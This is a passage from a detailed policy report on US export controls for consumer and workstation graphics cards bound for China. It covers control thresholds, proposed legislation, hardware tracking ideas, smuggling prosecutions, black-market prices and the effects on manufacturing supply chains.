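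Perhaps the biggest difference between the 1990s controls and controls on graphics cards is how much hardware a buyer needs. In the 1990s one diverted machine could be a serious loss for the United States. Russia's nuclear weapons designers obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and the US government negotiated for two years to have them moved. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 56,000 RTX 5090s at the efficiency of Puro-2B. A control that let through several thousand cards a year would have failed by 1990s standards. It could still keep a developer from assembling a 56,000-card cluster, though it would not stop a laboratory that needs 24 cards.

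## Ways to extend controls to consumer cards

BIS could extend the controls to most powerful gaming cards by deleting one note from its control list, but this would require a licence for cards that cost as little as $299. A rule based on memory size or on the number of cards ordered would affect fewer gamers and more of the hardware that Chinese technology companies have been ordering. The main proposals in Congress include neither change, and the two chip amendments that House members drafted in June 2026 both exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

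### What BIS has to weigh

BIS can amend entry 3A090 without Congress and without consulting the public first. When commenters complained about this, BIS replied in the Federal Register in October 2023 that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to impose a control without proposing it first. The act also exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions.

Under the act, BIS should weigh the effect on the economy and restrict exports only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. The act also states that controls imposed by one country alone tend to work less well on goods that are widely available from foreign sources. These are statements of policy and set no precise test for a new rule.

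Nvidia and AMD design nearly all powerful gaming cards, so foreign sources offer few substitutes. The main alternative for an AI developer is a Chinese AI chip. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecast that Chinese AI chips would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. It also estimated that a determined Chinese effort to stockpile gaming cards would yield at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own chip production. If that is right, a stricter rule would deny China fairly little. But Chinese companies were still short of computing power in 2026, so there were evidently not enough domestic chips.

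Allied governments would not have to adopt matching rules for gaming cards. The foreign direct product rule already covers Nvidia and AMD chips made in Taiwan, and no ally has a company that makes comparable cards. Chipmaking machines are different because they come partly from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The MATCH Act, a bill to restrict those machines, gives partner countries 150 days to align their controls (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). For gaming cards, the United States would need its allies mainly for enforcement, since their shops sell the same products.

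### Ending the exemption

Without the exemption in Note 2, BIS would judge gaming cards by the same thresholds as data-centre chips. Current gaming chips have a high enough performance density to need a licence once their total processing performance (TPP) reaches 1,600. Ending the exemption would therefore have almost the same effect as lowering the TPP limit for gaming cards from 4,800 to 1,600.

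A clear advantage of the change is that licence requirements would no longer depend on how a card is labelled. The RTX PRO 5500 would need a licence for China whether Nvidia sold it for workstations or for servers. Gaming cards could still qualify for License Exception NAC, but its notice procedure does not work for retail sales.

IAPS recommended keeping the distinction between data-centre and other chips for now. It argued that chip designers can get around most technical definitions, and it knew of no proposed definition that was good enough. It wanted BIS to replace the marketing test with a technical definition once somebody had found a good enough one.

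### Lowering the limit

The table shows which cards would need a licence for China at three possible limits. The TPP figures come from the AI speeds that Nvidia and AMD advertise, except for the RTX PRO 5500, whose TPP is presumably just under the current limit.

| Card | TPP | 4,800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | yes | yes | yes |
| RTX PRO 5500 (workstation) | under 4,800 | no | yes | yes |
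| RTX 5090 D and D V2 | 4,750 | no | yes | yes |
| RTX PRO 5000 (workstation) | 4,128 | no | yes | yes |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | no | yes | yes |
| AMD RX 9070 XT | 3,114 | no | yes | yes |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | no | yes | yes |
| AMD RX 9070 | 2,330 | no | no | yes |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | no | no | yes |
| AMD RX 9060 XT | 1,642 | no | no | yes |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,518 | no | no | no |
| RTX 5060 | 1,228 | no | no | no |

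A limit of 2,400 would cover the RX 9070 XT, which cost $599 at launch. A limit of 1,600 would also cover the RX 9060 XT, a $299 card, although AMD could exempt it again by lowering its clock speed by 3%. A limit of 4,000 would be better targeted because it would cover both workstation cards and the China-specific variants of the RTX 5090, but not the RTX 5080.

Nvidia would probably respond by slowing the matrix operations again, as it did for the RTX 5090 D. There is a limit to how far this works, because the TPP formula also applies to the general arithmetic units that games depend on. The RTX 5090's general units do 104.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second:

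104.8 × 32 ≈ 3,354

Nvidia can meet a limit above that figure by slowing only the matrix operations, so the slowdown mostly affects AI users. With a limit of 2,400, it would also have to slow the RTX 5090's general units by 28%, and with a limit of 1,600, by more than half.

The lower limits would thus hurt gamers directly, while a limit of 4,000 might not hurt Chinese AI companies very much. Nvidia could bring the RTX PRO 5500 under that limit by cutting its matrix speed by about 17%. The companies want the card mainly for inference, where memory bandwidth often matters more than matrix speed.

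If BIS ended the exemption entirely, a manufacturer could also avoid the controls by using a larger chip. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside the entry if it measures at least about 750 square millimetres, roughly the size of the RTX 5090's chip. Slowed to that level, the RTX 5090's chip could do a third more general arithmetic than an RTX 5080 but a third less matrix arithmetic. This would suit gamers better than AI developers, but Nvidia would be using a chip twice as large as the RTX 5080's.

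Fixed limits can also cover products that nobody meant to control. *A Growing Yard*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a few ordinary server processors already met the thresholds for AI chips. It projected that a larger share would meet them as manufacturers improved server processors for AI work. Lower limits would cover such products sooner.

### Limits on memory and connections

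Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed limits on bandwidth. His AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China and other adversaries. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out similar controls as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers chips that meet TPP thresholds much like BIS's, and also any chip that reaches one of these limits:

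- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The next table applies the bandwidth limits to several cards, counting a PCIe slot's speed in both directions.

| Card | Memory bandwidth | With connection | Reaches a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 GB/s | 4,900 GB/s | yes |
| RTX 5090 and 5090 D | 1,792 GB/s | 1,920 GB/s | yes |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 1,398 GB/s | 1,526 GB/s | no |
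| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,344 GB/s | 1,472 GB/s | no |
| RTX 4090 | 1,008 GB/s | 1,072 GB/s | no |

Applying a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s to gaming cards would change little now, because two of the cards that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers are already just under it. Even the original RTX 5090 D would lose only 22% of its bandwidth, and a buyer could make up for that with 28% more cards. A much lower limit would affect games, which also need fast memory. The RTX 5080, for example, has 960 GB/s.

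Mast's limits would not apply to gaming cards, because the amendment excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Unlike BIS's exemption, this exclusion has no performance ceiling, so it would cover the RTX 5090. BIS could keep requiring a licence for that card under its own rule.

The exclusion matters even more for the RTX PRO 5500. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the amendment would require BIS to refuse every licence for China if the TPP is at least 2,400 and the density at least 1.6. The RTX PRO 5500 almost certainly exceeds both figures. Whether it could be legally exported to China would depend on whether a "Workstation Edition" that fits in a rack counts as a data-centre product, a term the amendment does not define.

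Memory size would separate gaming from AI work better than bandwidth does. The gaming cards in the tables have at most 32 gigabytes, while the RTX PRO 5500 has 84 and the RTX PRO 5000 has 48 or 72. If BIS required a licence for cards with more than 32 gigabytes, gamers would not be affected. Chinese engineers and film studios would lose easy access to the larger workstation cards, and AI companies would have to split models between more cards. Workshops in China could still add memory, but BIS could make that harder by exempting only cards that will not start if their memory has been altered.

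A separate limit on interconnect speed would not restrict gaming cards, because they have only a PCIe connection, which is far slower than any threshold meant for accelerators.

### Controlling the buyer or the quantity

BIS can also restrict who receives a card or how many they receive. IAPS favoured this approach. It recommended that BIS refuse licence exceptions to companies on its lists of restricted buyers and to their close partners. BIS would also refuse exceptions for any future gaming card highly suitable for large AI workloads. To use an exception, exporters would have to investigate their customers. IAPS estimated that better policy and enforcement together could cut the number of cards a Chinese stockpiler obtained to about a third.

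These recommendations, however, would not cover cards below the 4,800 limit. Such cards need no licence under 3A090, so their exporters do not need an exception that BIS could refuse. To control sales of the RTX 5090 D or the RTX PRO 5500 in this way, BIS would have to write a new requirement that depends on the buyer. It took a similar step for overseas data centres with its November 2026 rule (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

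A limit on quantity could work in the same way. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule let each buyer in many countries obtain about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a lower limit for countries suspected of passing chips on, but kept the 1,700 limit for chips with certified security features. The proposal was meant to stop smuggling through third countries, but BIS could apply a similar allowance to gaming and workstation cards for China.

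1,700 H100s have about the same TPP as 4,000 RTX 5090s. An allowance of that size would have let the Tsinghua University team train Puro-2B on its 96 cards, but Tansun Technology would have needed a licence for its 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s. The allowance would not prevent a training run like DeepSeek-V3's, which might take about 5,500 RTX 5090s, because a company could buy that many in two years.

A manufacturer cannot get around a quantity limit by redesigning its cards, although a buyer can do so by splitting an order between several companies. Nvidia would easily notice an order for a million cards but would have more trouble noticing that a hundred shops were selling to the same customer.

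### Cards that cannot join large clusters

When BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, it invited proposals for technical features that would stop a controlled chip from working with large numbers of others to train large AI models. Chips with such a feature might be exempt from the controls despite their speed.

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) examined two possible mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a study for the research organisation RAND. With "offline licensing", a chip keeps running only if its owner regularly obtains a new authorisation code. A "fixed set" lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a small, predetermined group of other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggested encrypting the links between chips, which could also limit how many chips an owner can connect.

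In a January 2024 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered such mechanisms mainly suitable for data-centre chips, but added that limited versions might be useful on gaming cards if the government ever put export controls on them (CNAS 2024). It also warned that existing technology was not yet robust enough to withstand owners who actively try to defeat it. The Puro-2B team's modified drivers show how easily a software restriction can fail.

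A fixed set is hard to apply to gaming cards because they have no dedicated link between chips to restrict. They exchange data with other chips through the PCIe slot, and the card cannot distinguish a game's data from that of a training run on another server. A designer could instead limit the data that leaves the card through the slot, since games mostly send data into the card and the finished picture usually leaves through the display cable. Some laptops would need an exception because they send the picture back through the main processor, which requires about 2 GB/s at 4K and 60 frames a second.

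The table estimates how a limit of 100 megabytes a second on outgoing data would affect different jobs. It assumes 16-bit numbers, training steps of 4 seconds for the small model, and cards that do 200 trillion operations a second.

| Job | Data leaving each card | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model in a pipeline of 35 cards | 32 KB per token | about 3,100 tokens a second instead of up to 16,700 |
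| Training a 1-billion-parameter model, one copy per card | 2 GB per step | about six times as long |
| The same, with copies averaged every 500 steps | 2 GB per 500 steps | about 1% longer |
| Running a 70-billion-parameter model in a pipeline | 16 KB per token | none below about 6,100 tokens a second |
| Running a model on one card | a few bytes per token | none |

The limit would seriously hinder training large models, which BIS wanted to prevent. But developers of small models could avoid most of the delay by exchanging data less often. Inference would be almost unaffected, even with a model split across several cards. In CloudRift's test, two RTX 5090s running Llama 3.3 70B processed only about 1,200 tokens a second, counting input and output, so as a pipeline they would have stayed far below the limit.

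Exempting only cards with such a feature would therefore do little to prevent the use for which Chinese companies reportedly want the RTX PRO 5500. It also would not stop companies from using the cards to generate training data for reinforcement learning, since each card only has to send out the text it produces.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify that advanced chips have not ended up in China or another restricted country. It would help enforce the existing controls but would not require a licence for any new card.

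The first version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covered some gaming cards. It defined its scope by classification numbers, including 3A090, which the RTX 4090 carries, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs*. The current proposal, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 28, 2026), is narrower. It leaves out chips and products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so it does not cover the RTX 4090 or 5090. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also concluded that consumer hardware in general is outside the proposal's scope.

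Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. It could accept inspections of the buyer's site, regular declarations by a trusted company that still controls the chips, or location checks by "ping". In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's distance cannot exceed:

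distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if somebody has copied the secret key it uses to identify itself.

The June text of the Chip Security Act states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, but it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Similarly, the act would not make BIS require location checks on gaming cards, but BIS could still do so under other powers. Nvidia has campaigned against backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that the act explicitly forbids them, which slightly overstates the text.

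People also disagree about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not comment. On November 30 the company announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits, as Faisal reported.

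The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The House could vote on the defence bill that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

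Location checks would be of limited use for gaming cards even if Congress required them. They could show that an RTX 5090 sold in Singapore was now in Shenzhen, but only if the card went online and its software was intact. They would also record the approximate location of millions of private computers. They would not restrict the RTX 5090 D, which is in China lawfully.

### The argument over leaving consumer chips alone

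Many researchers who favour controls on computing power want to exempt consumer hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can regulate AI through computing power because large clusters are easy to detect and count and few companies make the chips. They recommended exempting small-scale computing because the most capable models come from large data centres, and rules on home computers would intrude on many people's privacy.

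The hardware trend gives this view some support. IAPS expected data-centre chips to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. It noted that manufacturers have a reason to widen the gap because they earn more from data-centre products, but warned that this could reverse if gaming cards became their only way to sell to Chinese AI developers. The RTX PRO 5500, with its large memory, fits that warning fairly well.

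Stan reported Nvidia's complaint that the curbs are "outdated", and the figures partly support it. When BIS set the 4,800 limit for gaming cards in 2023, it was about 30% of an H100's TPP. A leading accelerator, the B300, now has a TPP of about 60,000, so the limit is only 8% of that. If BIS had kept the ratio at 30%, the limit would be about 18,000 and the RTX 5090 would be exempt.

That argument works only if the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind. If BIS wants to deny China a particular ability, such as running a model that can find software flaws, faster chips in American hands don't help. An RTX 5090 can still do what it could when it was new, and better software lets it do more.

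Better training methods also weaken the case for leaving gaming cards uncontrolled. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If this continued for four years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 64, and a model that takes 56,000 RTX 5090s to train today would take about 900. Some of the improvements work best on large clusters, so smaller ones might benefit less. Leading developers would have better models by then, but the older model might still be dangerous.

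Some dangerous models may need little computation. CNAS (2024) argued that developers could use uncontrolled hardware, including gaming cards, to build specialised models fairly cheaply for the uses that concern BIS. This is a good reason to doubt that controls on large clusters are enough, but a weaker reason to control gaming cards, since a project that needs only a few dozen could probably get them under any of these rules.

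Some proposals for international agreements count the computing power of a whole cluster, so they don't need to distinguish gaming chips from data-centre chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that governments monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If gaming cards counted towards that total, the threshold would be about 38 RTX 5090s by TPP, or 75 by 16-bit speed with 32-bit totals. The Puro-2B team would have been below it with its first 24 cards and above it with 96. A gamer with one card would be far below it, so such a rule could cover consumer hardware without requiring a licence for each sale. But inspectors would have to find rooms with a few dozen gaming cards, which use no more electricity than a small workshop.

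## Smuggling and the policing of retail sales

The United States can probably make it hard for a Chinese company to assemble tens of thousands of smuggled gaming cards, but it can't stop a determined buyer from getting a few dozen. Chinese buyers have obtained the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which exceed the export limit, at moderate premiums. US prosecutors have mostly pursued people accused of smuggling servers full of accelerators. The best-known check on buyers in American shops is a form that one retailer introduced in autumn 2026, apparently without being legally required to.

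### Why gaming cards are harder to police

Anyone in the United States may buy an RTX 5090, but sending the card to China without a licence is an offence. Officials therefore have to look for diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a buyer or country for which a licence was required.

| | RTX 5090 | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 at launch | at least $200,000 |
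| Weight | a few kilograms | over 100 kilograms |
| Usual sellers | distributors, shops, private individuals | server makers and their resellers |
| Number needed for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 56,000 cards | 1,500 servers |

Carrying cards in travellers' luggage is practical mainly for small buyers. If each traveller carried five cards, five trips would supply the 24 RTX 5090s that the Puro-2B team started with. A cluster of 56,000 cards would take more than 11,000 trips, so its owner would need freight companies and bulk orders, which leave invoices and customs records.

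Resale is a bigger problem for consumer graphics cards than for data-centre accelerators. A gamer can sell a card to a stranger after a year and not know where it went next. Owners of accelerators can resell them too, but investigators would have far fewer owners to question.

### The Lui case

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he faces three charges over servers that contained restricted graphics processors. Prosecutors still have to prove their allegations in court.

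Prosecutors allege that Earthmade bought the servers in 2023 and 2024, gave the manufacturers false documents about the final users, and sent the goods to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024, according to the indictment as summarised in *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges and up to 10 years for smuggling. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, but the summary identifies the recipient of the one shipment it describes in detail only as a buyer based in China.

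The case has drawn attention among gamers because it names the RTX 4090 and 5090 (Connor 2026, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*), but this is weak evidence that Earthmade shipped many of them. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar 2026) describes an order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s would have cost about $22,000 even at the Chinese prices of late 2023, while eight H100s cost about $200,000, so the servers almost certainly contained data-centre accelerators. The RTX 5090 went on sale only in January 2025, after the period of the alleged purchases, so prosecutors may have mentioned it just as an example of a restricted product.

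### Other prosecutions

The clearest finding of guilt comes from Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI hardware, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Two other businessmen arrested in the operation had only been accused at that point.

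The largest case is against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and two other men. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. According to Gizmodo, prosecutors allege that the scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which went to China within a few weeks.

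Prosecutors also bring much smaller cases. The U.S. Department of Justice accused four people of exporting 400 A100s in a scheme that involved $3.89 million in transfers (*U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). It also alleged that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

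None of these cases seems to be mainly about gaming cards, though people may still smuggle them. Investigators have good reason to focus on accelerators, because a single shipment can be worth millions of dollars and the buyer can do more with it.

### The Gamers Nexus investigation

A film by Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, offers more direct evidence about graphics cards. The film came out in August 2025, and a written version, Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), followed that December. The team booked 20 days of hotels in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. They spoke to middlemen who match buyers with suppliers, owners of trading companies, people who use the chips, and repair shops that rebuild restricted cards with more memory. They also found a pile of chips that the United States now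 restricts, and a professor insisted to them that these were "legally obtained".

The supply chain began partly in American shops. The team interviewed a Chinese national living in the United States who bought graphics cards there and sent their processors to Chinese companies. One of the outlet's viewers met another smuggler, called "The Plug" in the film, who drove around several western states with card-testing equipment in his car.

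These interviews are good evidence that the trade exists and that people in China discuss it fairly openly. Buying the chips is not a crime there, so the Chinese interviewees had little reason to hide what they did. Several used the idiom "open one eye, close one eye", meaning to turn a blind eye. The American buyer had more to lose by talking, which makes that buyer's account more credible.

The film can't establish the size of the trade, which Gamers Nexus describes as worth billions of dollars a year. Each interviewee had led the team to somebody else, so they probably came from a few connected networks. A restricted card on a workbench in Shenzhen also doesn't prove smuggling, because it may have arrived before the restriction began.

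### The declaration at Micro Center

In autumn 2026, the American retailer Micro Center began asking buyers of the RTX 5090 to sign a form identifying themselves and promising not to export the card. A customer in Tustin, California, posted the form online after buying a prebuilt computer containing the card. The store also scanned the customer's driving licence, and the manager said the procedure was two days old, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*.

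Buyers give their legal name, address, telephone number, email address and photo ID. If the card is for somebody else, they must also state who will use it, where and for what, according to 凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026). Morales (2026), in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, quotes the form's rule as "NO EXPORT - NO EXCEPTIONS".

No federal rule appears to require the form, although it follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). BIS has long advised exporters to find out who will use a product, where and for what, and to heed warning signs. A shop that sells only to Americans is not an exporter, but US rules forbid anyone from selling a controlled item knowing that the buyer intends to export it illegally. The form gives Micro Center some protection if a customer is a smuggler.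 It would also help prosecutors show that the customer knew about the restriction.

The promise is stricter than the law. A gamer who moved to Germany with an RTX 5090 would break the promise, even though the card needs no licence for Germany under entry 3A090.

It is unclear whether anyone could trace a card after it is sold. HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that the store manager told the customer Micro Center could do so by serial number, but 凤凰网 noted that the form has no field for one. The shop may record the number separately at the sale. Even then, the record would identify only the first buyer, who could say the card was resold or stolen.

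A limit on purchases might achieve more. TechSpot reported that two Reddit users claimed Micro Center refuses to sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who has ever bought one there. If so, a smuggler would need 24 people to buy 24 cards from the chain. But other retailers, online marketplaces and private owners also sell the card, so a rule at one chain mostly slows a smuggler down.

### Checks on distributors and traders

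Nvidia can check its business customers more easily than a shop can check the public. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that the company cut the number of approved buyers in Asia after pressure from Washington. Nvidia sent inspectors to some customers and telephoned others to find out whether their businesses were genuine. These checks were for AI chips, but Nvidia could also check the board partners and distributors that handle gaming cards in bulk, which are far fewer in number than shops.

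Such checks work less well when the goods pass through several intermediaries that appear legitimate. Connor (2026), in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, covered a September report that traced restricted chips to China through universities, Southeast Asian traders and companies with unclear ownership. The $4.6 billion figure describes the importer's size, not the amount of smuggling, since an importer that large may do most of its business lawfully.

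US officials are also tightening the rules for transit countries. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported on December 1, 2026, that the Commerce Department would require licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, except for businesses headquartered in the United States. This should make it harder to buy servers through a front company, but it would do little to stop someone from buying cards in an American shop and carrying them abroad.

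### What street prices show

The difference between Chinese and American prices gives some idea of how well a control works. Smuggling costs money, because traders have to pay for transport and middlemen and expect to lose some goods. If they compete with one another, the Chinese price should settle at roughly the foreign price plus these costs. A trader whose only extra cost was lost shipments would break even at this rate of loss:

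share of goods lost = premium ÷ (1 + premium)

The table applies the formula to prices from 2023 and 2025. The B200 figures come from a July 2025 Financial Times report.

| Product | Price in China | Compared with | Premium | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, late 2023 | over $2,700 | $1,599 launch price | about 70% | 41% |
| RTX 5090, 2025 | under $3,500 | $1,999 launch price | at most 75% | 43% |
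| The same, if US shops charged $2,500 | under $3,500 | $2,500 | at most 40% | 29% |
| Eight B200s in a server, July 2025 | about $420,000–490,000 | US price | about 50% | 33% |

Traders also need a profit and some reward for risking prison, so they must have expected to lose considerably less than these shares. American shops also often charged more than the launch price, so the premium on the RTX 5090 was probably below 75%.

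Judging by these premiums, gaming cards and accelerators cost about the same to smuggle relative to their value, which doesn't support the idea that gaming cards leak into China much more easily. This may be because a server worth almost half a million dollars justifies a front company and false papers, while a trader in gaming cards has to repeat a small transaction many times.

A small premium on restricted gaming cards could mean either that smugglers are bringing in large numbers or that demand is weak. Demand may well have been weak in 2025, when some Chinese data centres had idle cards. That is less likely in late 2026, when the country's largest technology companies are short of computing power. If the premium is still small, smugglers are probably meeting most of the demand.

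American prices have risen sharply since then. By October 2026, an RTX 5090 usually cost more than $7,000 in the United States, according to TechSpot. Chinese buyers are very unlikely to still be paying under $3,500, because traders could then profit by shipping cards from China to the United States. At $7,000, the card costs about $33 per teraflop of 16-bit speed, compared with about $25 for an H100 at the price used earlier. It still offers almost twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H100, so the incentive to smuggle it now comes mainly from its use for inference.

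### How much gets through, and who is looking

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. No comparable estimate seems to exist for gaming cards.

If the smuggled chips were about as fast as an H100, 140,000 of them would do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 660,000 RTX 5090s. The million gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies bought in a year equal roughly 150,000 to 260,000 H100s, so the smuggled chips would nearly match them and be much better for training. On these figures, the smuggling of accelerators is a more serious gap in the controls than the smuggling of gaming cards.

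A few large operations may account for much of the total. At the price in the Lui case, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy about 9,000 servers with some 70,000 accelerators, though newer models cost more. Breaking up one network can do a lot of damage to such a trade, whereas a trade in gaming cards that relied on many people buying a few cards each would survive the loss of any one buyer.

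BIS has few people for this work. Grunewald and Fist noted that all of Southeast Asia and Australia was covered by a single export control officer, an official posted abroad to check where goods end up. In the 1990s, officials could not keep up with inspections of fast computers, which were much less common than the RTX 5090 is now.

Stopping the alleged order of 27 servers would have kept 216 accelerators out of China, if each server held eight. To block the same amount of processing power, officials would have to intercept about 1,000 RTX 5090s, which would mean catching 200 travellers carrying five cards each. If BIS wanted to enforce a wider control on gaming cards, inspecting the distributors and board partners that handle them by the pallet would work better than searching luggage or questioning people in shops.

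## Economic and supply-chain costs

Banning most gaming cards from China would probably cost Nvidia less than 2% of its revenue, and very little as long as it can sell every chip it makes. A ban could do more harm to buyers in other countries, because factories in China build many of the cards sold elsewhere and would no longer receive the chips. Both statements are projections, and measured costs exist only for earlier controls, most of which concerned accelerators or particular Chinese companies.

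### Cards built in China for other countries

After TSMC makes a graphics chip in Taiwan, a board partner mounts it on a circuit board with memory and a cooler and sells the finished card. Many board partners do this work in China. Sending a controlled chip to a factory in Shenzhen counts as an export to China, even if the finished card is meant for sale in Chicago.

BIS tried to keep this from disrupting production by issuing temporary general licences, which are standing permissions that any qualifying company can use without applying. The one it issued with the first chip controls in October 2022 allowed some manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere. The aim was to limit the short-term effect on the supply chain, according to the Federal Register. When the controls reached the RTX 4090 a year later, BIS added a licence that let companies assemble, test and distribute advanced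 chips in China, under two main conditions:

- Neither the company doing the work nor its ultimate parent could have its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The finished goods had to be for use outside all the countries for which the chips needed a licence.

Under the licence, a Taiwanese board partner could keep building RTX 4090s in its Chinese factory for the United States or Germany, but not for Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. Colorful, a board partner based in Shenzhen, could not use the licence.

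The licence for chips expired at the end of 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given some other items another year, but *Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), a government notice to exporters, left the date for chips unchanged. By May 2026 the paragraph that had contained the licence was empty in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*. It is also empty in BIS's own text, and none of the remaining general orders covers the assembly of graphics cards. A board partner that wants to build RTX 5090s in China for American customers now seems to need either an individual licence or BIS's agreement under License Exception NAC.

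At least one large board partner prepared early. TrendForce (2024) reported that PC Partner, a Hong Kong company and the world's second-largest maker of graphics cards, was moving its headquarters to Singapore and planning a factory in Batam, Indonesia. TrendForce linked the timing to the upcoming launch of the RTX 5090. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the new headquarters may have made the company eligible for the temporary licence. The Indonesian factory would remove its need for that licence.

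Chips for gaming cards with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 can still go to any Chinese factory. Lowering the limit to 1,600 would also cover the chips for the RTX 5070, 5070 Ti and 5080, which presumably sell in much larger numbers than the RTX 5090. Board partners would then have to move far more production out of China, and gamers in Europe and America would face shortages until the move was complete. BIS could avoid most of this disruption by issuing a new general licence with the rule, but some controlled chips might then go missing from Chinese factories.

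### The RTX 4090 in 2023 and the RTX 5090 D in 2025

BIS published the rule restricting the RTX 4090 in October 2023 and gave companies until November 17 to comply. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 being 'unlaunched' from China board partners quietly*, Nvidia sent more of the card's chips to China around this time. Board partners then quietly withdrew the card there to make way for the RTX 4090 D. The pallets of RTX 4090s that later turned up in Chinese conversion factories had reportedly also arrived before the deadline.

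When companies asked for more time to adapt to new rules, BIS replied that delaying the 2022 controls by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. Even one month's notice seems to have been enough for buyers to build up useful stocks of graphics cards.

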